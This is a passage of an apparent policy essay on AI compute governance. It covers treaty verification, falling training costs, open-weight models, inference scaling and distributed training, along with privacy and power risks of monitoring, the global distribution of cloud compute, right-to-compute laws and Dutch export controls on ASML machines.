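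States could sign a treaty before these tools are ready, but it would be much less selective. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) argues that pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed shut. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. Verification would therefore make a treaty easier to accept, since a government could give up some uses of its chips and keep the rest.

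### The politics of 2026

Verification gained support within the AI industry in 2026. On 28 July, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter. The passage quoted in that paper does not say when the tools should be used.

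Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and listed four possible international agreements. McKay (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of* that these were, from easiest to hardest, a ban on obviously malicious uses such as bioweapons, tests for acute risks before release, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and a full slowdown or pause. McKay is suspicious of the plan, partly because Amodei thought the last option unlikely and two rivals, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, immediately agreed with the plan.

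The order would be different if it depended only on how easily states could check compliance. A ban on designing bioweapons would be very hard to verify through compute, because one person's questions to a model use very little compute. To verify a speed limit, inspectors would need to know what each company's chips were doing. A total pause, with the chips switched off, would be easier to verify than either, at least in known data centres.

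Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project proposed rules for dividing up a company's compute. In one version, a company would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research. Auditors inside the company would check this. The company would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety research, which would discourage it from passing off other work as safety. At most 5% would be left for everything else. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, that is 50,000 chips, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about two months. The rule would therefore slow such a company considerably but not stop it from training large models.

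In November, Lifland (2026) argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that audited disclosure should come first. Companies would regularly report how much compute they used for AI research, safety research and outside customers. Auditors would check that the compute they could see matched the report, and that the company had no other compute. Baker and colleagues set much the same tasks for treaty inspectors.

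Lifland considers disclosure necessary for almost any slowdown short of switching the chips off, because a company could otherwise break most rules by moving the forbidden work to compute that nobody was watching. Disclosure would let regulators limit research as well as training runs. If they delayed only the training runs, researchers would keep finding better methods. China might steal those methods during the delay, and the company could use them all at once when it was allowed to train.

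Sorting the work into categories would be difficult. A company could have its public model do AI research and record this as serving customers, or buy the same service from a competitor. Lifland raises both possibilities and rates overall confidence in the argument as medium. A disclosure rule within the United States would also do little to reassure China, which would have to trust American auditors. The rule would be useful internationally for developing methods and definitions that a treaty could later adopt, and Lifland and colleagues want domestic rules to lead to international ones.

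*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, is the most direct attempt to involve both the United States and China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge is one of its 12 authors. The paper examines past cooperation between the two countries and discusses three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It does not claim that a system is ready, and calls for more research and testing and for discussions with governments and companies.

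Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification technology that both would trust. Chinese officials might suspect network taps from a British or American firm of being spying equipment even if the taps passed every test, and American officials would probably feel the same about Chinese ones. The nuclear powers faced a similar problem. One precedent Amodo cites is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

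## Do cheaper and more dispersed AI systems undo the case?

Most of the checks described so far work best when a dangerous model needs thousands of chips in one place, which is becoming less true. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, and they get better results from finished models by running them for longer. Some developers publish models that nearly match the best private ones, and engineers are learning to train models across separate sites. These changes weaken some mechanisms more than others.

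### The falling cost of a capability

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give an example from image recognition. Training a system to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Chip performance per dollar roughly doubled every two years, and better algorithms halved the number of operations needed every nine months. Together, these improvements would cut the cost about 160-fold over four years, close to the actual fall in price.

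Researchers disagree about how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling for language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, still uses a 2024 study of 231 models by Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the fall at about ninefold a year among the models with the most efficient methods, with a range from 3 to 40. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the fall might be 60-fold a year, based on the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. In Epoch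 AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50.

If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

t = 1 ÷ log10(r) years

The table shows how soon a capability that now takes 10^25 FLOP would take 10^24.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Time from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP |
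|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7-fold | 28 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9-fold | 13 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

The price falls even faster, because chips are also improving. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Together with a tenfold gain in efficiency, that would cut the cost of a given capability about 15-fold in a year, from $7 million to less than $500,000.

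Ho calls the evidence for all these rates shoddy. Companies rarely disclose their training compute, and the tests used to compare models soon become too easy for them. A critic has argued that one of Ho's own earlier estimates may be up to nine times too high. Ho also suspects that most of the gain comes from better data, including text that larger models generate. In one early case, developers trained a small model to imitate a larger one and kept 97% of its capabilities for 3% of the compute, but this required someone to train the larger model first.

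Small developers may also benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares old and new model designs in small experiments. It finds that the most important improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. At around 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20, compared with the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated for the field. However, the experiments stop at about 10^18 FLOP, far below any size that concerns regulators.

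Even the slowest rate in the table gradually makes fixed thresholds too high and, as *The Closing Window* (2026) points out, lets developers reach a dangerous capability on small clusters that nobody monitors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that at a threefold yearly gain, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. Koopmanschap and Barten's work on hidden data centres suggests that satellites could easily miss the smaller site.

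### Buying time at the frontier

Pilz and colleagues accept that capabilities spread, but point out that efficiency also helps the leaders. They describe an *access effect*, in which more people can afford a given capability, and a *performance effect*, in which everyone, including the largest developer, gets a better model for the same money. A small company may therefore catch up with last year's best model while the largest companies move on to something new. The leaders have also been increasing their spending and keeping their methods secret. With training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, they would advance each year as if their compute had grown 50-fold.

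New dangers should therefore appear first in the models of a few companies that governments can identify. How long the rest take to follow depends on the gap in compute. If a leader used k times as much compute as a smaller developer can afford, and the smaller developer's compute stays the same, the delay is:

delay = log10(k) ÷ log10(r) years

With 100 times less compute, the smaller developer would be two years behind at Epoch AI's rate of tenfold a year, and more than four and a half years behind at the 2.7-fold rate.

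Pilz and colleagues want governments to use this delay to prepare. Leading developers would test their models and tell the authorities what they found. The developers could also use their best models to find and fix software flaws before people could exploit them with weaker models. If models began to help people design pathogens, governments could tighten controls on laboratory equipment and have companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests.

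This is a more modest aim than preventing dangerous models, and it depends on several conditions. The leaders' advantage shrinks when performance on a task nears its ceiling, as it did for reading handwritten digits once software passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. It also shrinks if leaders slow down for safety while others carry on. In some fields, a better model may not help the defender much. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very good protein model could easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one. The delay is useful only if governments act during it, and two years is a short time to pass a law and build a screening system.

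### Models that anyone can download

The calculation above assumes that a smaller developer has to train its own model. But some large developers publish their models' parameters. Anyone can download these "open-weight" models, run them and remove their safeguards.

The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed models. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the gap had averaged four months since January on its index of general capability. The gap is longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. The leading open-weight model was then GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

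These figures may make open models look better than they are, because developers can prepare a model for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on those with secret questions. Forecasts about the gap have also dated quickly. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Epoch AI's October estimate for cybersecurity, however, is at the lower end of Amodei's range.

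The lag is shorter than the gap in compute would suggest. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai (then better known as Zhipu) and MiniMax combined. At Epoch AI's rate of efficiency gains, a tenfold gap would mean a delay of about a year. Total spending is a rough guide to the size of any one model, but one would expect a shorter lag if followers learn from the leaders' published methods and model outputs.

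A policy that covers only the few companies at the frontier therefore gives governments perhaps four to ten months before anyone can download a similar model. That is enough time to fix urgent software flaws, but probably not to set up a new regulator. To gain more time, governments would also have to cover the developers of open-weight models. These companies still train on large clusters, so a compute threshold could identify them. But several of the most important are Chinese, and a European government has little power over what they publish.

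### More computing after the main training phase

Developers also now use more of their compute for reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to reason at length. The finished model can then work longer on a hard question, or produce many answers in parallel and choose the best. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated in 2025 on the later stages of training a smaller model.

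Toby Ord of AIGI worked out what this means for regulation in an essay of early 2025, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Earlier research suggested that ten times as much inference compute improves a model about as much as 3 to 10 times as much training compute. Ord turned this into a rule of thumb, in which each tenfold increase in inference counts as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute, the rule gives:

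24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8

The model would perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP, although its training compute was only a tenth of the AI Act's threshold.

In the essay, Ord wrote of "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds. The revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), which GovAI published in October 2025, is milder. It says that inference scaling complicates thresholds but does not necessarily mean abandoning them, since models with more training compute also benefit from extra inference. Ord suggests that regulators test models with a generous inference budget, and notes that the EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference into account.

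*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written during a MIRI fellowship, tested the rule against published results for many models, and its findings support the milder version. To score 70% on a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP used 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP used 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. Ord's rule predicts about 27 times as many, so extra inference substituted for training slightly better here than Ord assumed.

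But scores soon levelled off as models used more tokens, and models with more training compute did better at every inference budget. Extra inference might therefore make up for a tenfold difference in training compute, but the results give little support for the thousandfold jump in Ord's example. The study mostly covers mathematics and science, relies on estimates of training compute, and leaves out producing many answers and choosing the best. Newer models can also use more tokens before their scores level off.

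The effect on oversight depends on how many people use a model in this way. For the same 70-billion-parameter model, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP. An answer that uses 10,000 times as much compute takes 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, or about an hour on one H100. No cloud company would notice one customer doing that, but a company that answered a million such questions a day would need about 40,000 H100s.

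Inference scaling therefore weakens limits on training, but it could make oversight of large data centres more useful against harms that require running a model on a large scale. If a model needs 100 times as much compute for each task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks, and anyone who steals the model still needs enough chips to run it. But Ord expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls to become less effective at controlling who can use advanced AI, because inference does not have to happen in one place. The greatest worry is someone who needs only a few very good answers, for example about a biological weapon, because with inference scaling many more models could provide them.

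Developers can also use heavy inference to train the next model. A model reasons at length to produce good answers, the developer trains a new model to give those answers directly, and the process repeats. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. After three days it won all 100 games against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen any company succeed with this method for language models. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the method is becoming cheaper, since the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of capability has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year. That number is very uncertain, because other ways of averaging the same data give 27-fold and 32,000-fold.

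Training of this kind strengthens the case for monitoring developers' own data centres. It uses a lot of compute, which counts towards the AI Act's threshold, but it happens in private. Ord warns that the Act requires oversight only when a company puts the model on the EU market, so a developer could greatly improve its best model before outsiders learned of it.

### Training across separate sites

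Newer training methods let groups of chips work for longer without exchanging results, so the chips do not all have to be in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes *distributed* training, in which a developer spreads one run over several clusters, from *decentralised* training, in which a community of volunteers contributes the hardware.

By mid-2025, start-ups had trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, according to Kryś and colleagues, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. These models were small by frontier standards. Training one of that size would take only 9 × 10^23 FLOP even with 15 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the AI Act's threshold. Kryś and colleagues thought it unclear how far such methods could keep up with the frontier.

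The loss of efficiency depends mostly on the connection between sites. Suppose separate sites are training a model with 70 billion parameters and exchange a 140-gigabyte update after every ten minutes of work. At 1 gigabit per second, a good household connection, each exchange would take about 19 minutes, and the chips would be idle for almost two-thirds of the time. Over a dedicated line 100 times as fast, each exchange would take 11 seconds, and the chips would be idle about 2% of the time. Exchanging updates less often saves time but can make the training less effective, because the copies of the model drift apart. A large company with its own fibre between data centres can therefore spread out a run with much less loss of efficiency than volunteers can.

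Kryś and colleagues expect both forms to make training harder to detect, and they warn that developers could arrange their computing to stay below reporting thresholds. A decentralised run is also difficult to stop, because no single site controls it. However, they think export controls will remain relevant. Spreading a run across sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs, so a registry that counts chips would lose less of its value than a satellite search for large buildings.

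Mueller, quoted in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, takes the most sceptical position. He regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing and argues that governing it would require controlling all such computing, which is unrealistic at best. That goes too far for the present, when the largest models come from a few enormous sites. But Ansari thinks that if distributed training keeps growing, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training runs.

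### Dangerous models that were never large

Some models were always too small for compute governance to catch. Pilz and colleagues mention an early version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. A single H100 could do that in three days. AlphaFold is valuable to medicine, but a similar tool that predicted how viruses interact with human cells could help someone make a biological weapon.

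A threshold low enough to include AlphaFold would be 100,000 times lower than the AI Act's and would cover a huge number of harmless models. Sastry and colleagues conceded in their 2024 report that compute is a poor way to control specialised models. Controls on published biological data or on DNA orders are more promising because they apply regardless of the model's size. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but the exception, specialised biological models, involves one of the harms that advocates of compute governance cite most often.

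### How long each mechanism could last

Fixed training compute thresholds will probably become outdated first. If Epoch AI's best guess is right, a threshold aimed at a particular capability will be ten times too high after a year. Hooker made a similar criticism in 2024, and Ruiloba Portilla, who still considers thresholds useful, thinks regulators should adjust them as inference improves. A threshold meant only to identify the most advanced models can remain useful for longer if someone keeps raising it and leading developers keep using more training compute than everyone else.

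Cloud records and the monitoring of large data centres should remain useful as long as the best models need large sites, either for training or to serve millions of people. They will become less useful against someone who wants to reproduce an older capability. One H100 can perform about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in three months. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, that would be enough to reproduce a capability that now takes 10^25 FLOP in about three and a half years' time, or in about eight years' time at the 2.7-fold rate. Both estimates could be too short if efficiency gains really are smaller in small training runs. *The Closing Window* says that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

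Chip registries and export controls depend less on where the chips are, so distributed training weakens them less. Both will keep working as long as large numbers of chips remain important and governments can influence who makes them. Chinese production may eventually end that influence.

Treaties that ban training above a low compute limit are the most vulnerable to efficiency gains, because they aim to stop anyone from developing a capability. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall within two and a half years to the amount of computation one H100 can do in three months to keep blocking the same capability. Negotiators could slow these gains by also restricting research into better algorithms. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes most of that research as standard intellectual work that companies may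 automate relatively early, and inspectors can't count it the way they count chips.

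## What harm could compute governance do?

If dangerous models keep getting cheaper to train, governments that want to prevent them will have to watch more people and smaller computers. This would make the political objections to compute governance more serious, because its potential harm depends largely on how many people it covers and who controls it. Sastry and colleagues devote a chapter of their 2024 report to such harms, warning that compute governance could infringe civil liberties, "prop up the powerful" and entrench authoritarian governments.

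### What monitoring could reveal

Cloud companies' reports, chip registries and software that recognises training all give someone more information about what other people are computing. These checks pose little risk to individuals as long as they apply only to the largest customers. Even at the low rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million.

This protection disappears as the threshold falls. At the same rate, 10^23 FLOP would cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford, and the 10^20 FLOP used to train an early version of AlphaFold would cost about $70. The American executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained on biological sequences with more than 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its general threshold.

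Companies have more to lose from a leak. AI developers increasingly conceal how much compute they use, and a leak from a regulator would show competitors and rival states what investment it would take to copy a model. Sastry and colleagues note that developers may let only a few of their own staff see some of the details a regulator would want. Cloud companies also say little about where their large data centres are and how they run them, partly for security. A badly protected register could therefore help thieves steal a dangerous model and spread capabilities that the register was meant to restrict.

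In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue that secrecy also conflicts with the public interest once governments start to use compute as a means of control. They point out that Norway already requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

### Who could abuse a power to stop computation

A government might cut off its critics' access to compute, and large companies might lobby for rules that shut out smaller rivals. Sastry and colleagues cite historical research linking centralised power to the suppression of dissent, deeper inequality and poor economic decisions.

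Compute governance would also give cloud companies more power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control two-thirds of the world's cloud market, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), and some AI developers have exclusive partnerships with the largest providers. If providers had to check their customers, a developer might have to describe its plans to a company that has invested in its main competitor. Sastry and colleagues saw no sign in 2024 that providers were using their position for political ends. They would still prefer that cutting off a customer be decided by law, with the provider only carrying out the decision. That would move some discretion from cloud companies to the state.

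An international body could restrain individual governments, but it would hold more power than any of them. In the "Pause Button" proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, chips would have tamper-proof limits on computation, and large clusters could shut down automatically if they exceeded a threshold, which regulators could revise quickly. This is meant to make forbidden training technically infeasible as well as illegal, so a developer could not keep training while it challenged an unfair decision. Requiring several parties to approve each large training run would stop any one of them from acting alone, but it would also give each a veto over everyone else's research.

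An American case shows how a government might use such a power, although it concerned access to models, not chips. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to cut off every foreign national's access to the models, including that of its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had found ways to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

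Anthropic had no time to check its customers' nationalities, so it shut the models off for everyone. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Department of Commerce let more than 100 companies and some government agencies use Mythos 5 from 26 June. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, still without explaining them.

Officials may have had good reasons they could not publish, and much of this account comes from the company. But the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and without an explanation outsiders could not tell whether the action was a safety measure or a punishment. A remote off-switch in chips would give a government similar power over foreign companies it can't order to comply.

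Anton Leicht expects governments to take more control of frontier AI because the security risks are real. But in *Locked Down* he warns of "self-entrenching power concentration" that puts the technology in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He calls for security measures that also distribute some of the power.

### Countries with chips and countries without

A country can enforce its rules most easily on computers within its borders. Lehdonvirta and colleagues, working mainly at the Oxford Internet Institute, therefore studied which countries have AI compute. In October 2023 they listed every "cloud region" (a cluster of linked data centres that customers can choose by location) run by six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, using the companies' websites and customer interfaces. They recorded which of five types of Nvidia chip each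 region offered, and interviewed ten experts to help explain the results.

They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered the chips. Of those 101, China had 27 and the United States 22, together almost as many as the other 28 countries combined. But the American regions had better chips. Eight offered the H100, then the most powerful, and the only other region that did was in the Netherlands. Britain had two regions with the A100, the previous generation.

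Lehdonvirta and colleagues divided countries by what their chips could do:

| Group | Countries | Chips in the public cloud | What the government could control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | 15, besides the United States and China | A100 or H100, suited to training | Conditions for training models there |
| Compute South | 13 | Nothing newer than the V100 of 2017, better suited to inference | Which models run there |
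| Compute Desert | All the rest | None | Neither |

The census counted regions rather than chips, and one region may have far more chips than another. It also left out Google's TPUs, private clusters and government supercomputers. The experts thought American regions probably had more chips of each type, so a full count would probably show an even wider gap.

Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu later repeated the census with nine companies, including three European ones. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found AI chips in 132 of 225 regions, in 33 countries, 24 of which could support training. The EU had 27 of these regions, the United States 26 and China 22. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The first census had also counted Argentina, Chile and Peru, but they had only V100s, so the difference may reflect which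 chips the researchers included.

The EU's share looks much smaller when the regions are grouped by owner. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu therefore distinguish between where the data centres are, who owns them, and which country's companies supply the chips.

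Ownership matters because a company must obey its home government as well as its host. American law lets the authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. In June 2025, Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that it could not guarantee to withhold data stored in France from the American authorities, according to ciphertalk's *Sovereign Compute*. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, a study of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, finds that American companies operate 48% of them by value. Their role would help the American government enforce rules on chips already abroad, but it also means that a country can pay for a data centre on its own soil without fully controlling it.

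In countries without large data centres, customer checks would mean that local developers had to explain themselves to foreign companies, and possibly to foreign governments. If a foreign authority ordered a cloud company to cut off a customer, the customer's own government could do little about it. The census shows that few countries have large data centres. A small country that does have one could in principle benefit from compute governance, because it could set conditions for the data centre's use even without the United States' authority over the leading developers or a market like the EU's that they want to sell in.

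Rich countries in the Compute Desert can use diplomacy or build their own data centres. Lehdonvirta and colleagues think poorer countries there have few prospects of influencing AI through compute. They would still benefit if controls prevented a pandemic or a large cyberattack, but they would have no say in how much access to AI they gave up for that protection.

### The case for regulating uses

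Some critics oppose any control of compute and want to regulate how AI is used instead. They argue that most large computing jobs are harmless, and that a compute threshold burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Fraud and discrimination are illegal whether or not someone uses AI to commit them, and a law against harmful conduct, unlike a compute threshold, doesn't become outdated when training gets cheaper. Barkley and Chinault make this case in *Right to Compute Explained*, written for the Abundance Institute, an American group that promotes new technologies. They accept that the thresholds in SB 1047, a Californian bill vetoed in 2024, were aimed only at the largest developers, but argue that the bill would have made it easier to regulate smaller ones later.

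Montana turned this view into law in April 2025. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025), any restriction on the lawful use of computers must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that such a right "reverses the burden of proof", according to the institute's *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*. In February 2026 Thierer testified in support of a similar bill in Ohio. He blamed heavy regulation for Europe having only two of the world's 25 largest digital companies, while America has 18. This comparison is weak evidence, because Europe and America also differ in their capital markets and in how easily a company can expand across the continent. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* notes that the laws are convenient for corporations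 racing to build data centres.

Supporters of open models also worry that licensing could amount to a ban on publication. Once a developer publishes a model, it can't withdraw it or control who uses it, so it couldn't meet a licence that required such control. In July 2026 Mozilla, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and the French developer Mistral were among those that signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, also published by Microsoft (2026). The signatories ask for protections based on "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions on open models. They also ask governments to give start-ups and researchers more compute, so they do not object to every kind of compute policy. Nvidia, which would sell many of the chips, also signed. Mozilla's reason, given in Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, was that openness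 may be one of the most important routes to safety and security.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest version of the criticism, because they take catastrophic risks seriously. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that society should focus on resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and accidents. Narayanan adds that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power, and that trying to stop capabilities from spreading makes the shock more sudden when the attempt fails. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they call chip export controls a modest measure but say that, because of open models and public access, the best models are at most a few months ahead of those anyone can use. If they are right, a permanent system of control would delay the spread of capabilities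 very little.

Epoch AI's estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones, mostly four to ten months, broadly support them on timing. But Pilz and colleagues also wanted governments to use the delay to build defences, so modest controls are compatible with resilience. The argument is strongest against licences and off-switches, which concentrate the most power.

Regulating how people use AI also has weaknesses. Punishment comes too late if the harm is catastrophic, and enforcement can invade privacy more than counting chips does. Checking whether someone is asking a model for help with a weapon requires examining the conversation, which a record of chip-hours doesn't contain.

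### Testing the five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails to limit the harm:

| Guardrail | What it mostly answers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out small-scale and non-AI compute | Monitoring of individuals and small organisations | Power over large developers and their customers |
| Use privacy-preserving methods | Leaks of personal data and secrets | Unfair rules, even if the checks are discreet |
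| Reserve controls for harms that justify acting in advance | Interference with ordinary uses of AI | Disputes over which harms qualify |
| Review controls at least once a year | Outdated thresholds and lists | Reviews that extend the controls |
| Add legal and procedural safeguards | Arbitrary decisions at home | Decisions that affect people abroad |

Leaving out small computers protects privacy best, but it limits what compute governance can achieve. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a growing number of risky capabilities will then be achievable on hardware that nobody monitors. They propose using the large, governable computers to develop defences in time, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. A government that rejected this compromise would have to keep lowering its compute threshold, as Barkley and Chinault fear, although the debate in Brussels has so far been about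 raising one.

In theory, privacy-preserving methods could let a regulator learn only whether a computation followed the rules. There is a precedent in nuclear inspection, where "information barriers" confirm facts about a warhead without revealing its design. The equivalents for AI are mostly unfinished, but regulators can already take simple precautions, such as collecting less information and letting fewer officials see it.

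Reserving controls for exceptional harms comes close to meeting Montana's legal test, and a reporting rule for a few companies, justified by the risk of a catastrophe, might pass it. But Sastry and colleagues count threats to national security among the harms that can justify acting in advance, and the American government cited national security when it cut off Anthropic's models. Reserving controls for exceptional harms would not have prevented that order unless those harms were defined more narrowly.

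Procedural safeguards would have helped more. The report suggests legal limits on what regulators may demand and from whom, public consultation, whistleblower protection, independent inspectors within the regulator, and review by the courts. Consultation is too slow for an emergency, but regulators could still be required to give reasons and a hearing within days. These safeguards would be easiest to add to reporting rules, because a company can comply while it appeals. An off-switch could cause harm before a court reviewed the decision to use it.

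None of the five guardrails deals with fairness between countries. The procedural safeguards are explicitly domestic, so a start-up in Nairobi would gain no right to challenge a decision made in Washington or Beijing. Heim and colleagues suggest giving compute to low- and middle-income countries, which would widen access to AI, but the donor could withdraw the compute. Those countries would need a vote in whatever body sets the rules to share in its decisions, and the states that host most of the chips have little reason to offer one.

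## What have the UK and the EU done with the compute they can influence?

The governments of Britain and the EU countries have more influence over AI hardware than most others outside the United States and China, but that influence is still modest. Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI compute, according to *AI preparedness*, a set of policy proposals from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The United States has about 75%, according to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), cited in *The Frontier AI Scale-Up Problem* (Roupakia, 2026). The British compute review put the country's own share at 1.3%, but it counted only supercomputers, which leaves out most commercial data centres.

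DSIT (2025), then the UK government's technology department, published projections by the consultancy McKinsey that British demand for AI computing could grow from 1.8 gigawatts in 2024 to as much as 13.6 gigawatts in 2035. Without government action, supply could fall 5 gigawatts short of demand by 2030. The country's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,444 Nvidia chips and less than 0.4% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

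European countries also depend on foreign companies for the compute they do host. American companies design most of the chips, and European cloud companies ran only six of the 132 AI cloud regions that Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu counted. DSIT warned against relying too heavily on foreign infrastructure, and hoped that "AI Growth Zones" would provide at least 6 gigawatts of capacity in Britain by 2030. New data centres would bring more computing under British law, but they would still need American chips.

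McKinsey expected inference, the running of trained models, to rise from 16% of British demand for computing in 2023 to between 57% and 71% in 2035. If that happens, Britain will have more say over how people run models than over how developers train them.

### Dutch export licences

Europe's only major source of influence over chips is ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. The Dutch government decides which of its machines need an export licence and who gets one.

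The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China. ASML had a Chinese customer for one, but its export licence expired in 2019 and the government did not renew it, after pressure from the first Trump administration. When the United States introduced its chip controls in October 2022, it urged the Netherlands and Japan to follow. From September 2023, ASML also needed a licence to export its more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, which use the older technology that China's SMIC relies on. The Dutch government partly revoked one such licence at the end of that year. In September 2024, it extended the requirement to two older models, which the United States already controlled under its own rules.

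Dutch ministers said they wanted to keep Dutch technology out of foreign weapons, avoid depending on other countries for important goods, and protect the Dutch lead in chipmaking equipment. But each tightening followed an American request or rule. The United States has some power to insist because ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources made in San Diego. The licences have therefore mostly served the American aim of holding back China's chip industry, an aim the Dutch government partly shares.

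Export controls on ASML's machines have held SMIC back considerably, but they do very little to make AI development safer elsewhere. The Dutch government does not ask whether a Taiwanese factory that buys from ASML makes chips for careful or reckless developers.

Britain has no equivalent of ASML. In 2022, Heim and Anderljung advised Britain to work with allies, including the EU, Taiwan and NATO, to secure its supply of chips. In 2024 it joined the EU's Chips Joint Undertaking, which funds research. Membership may help British chip designers, but it gives the government no control over where AI chips go.

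### Conditions on public compute

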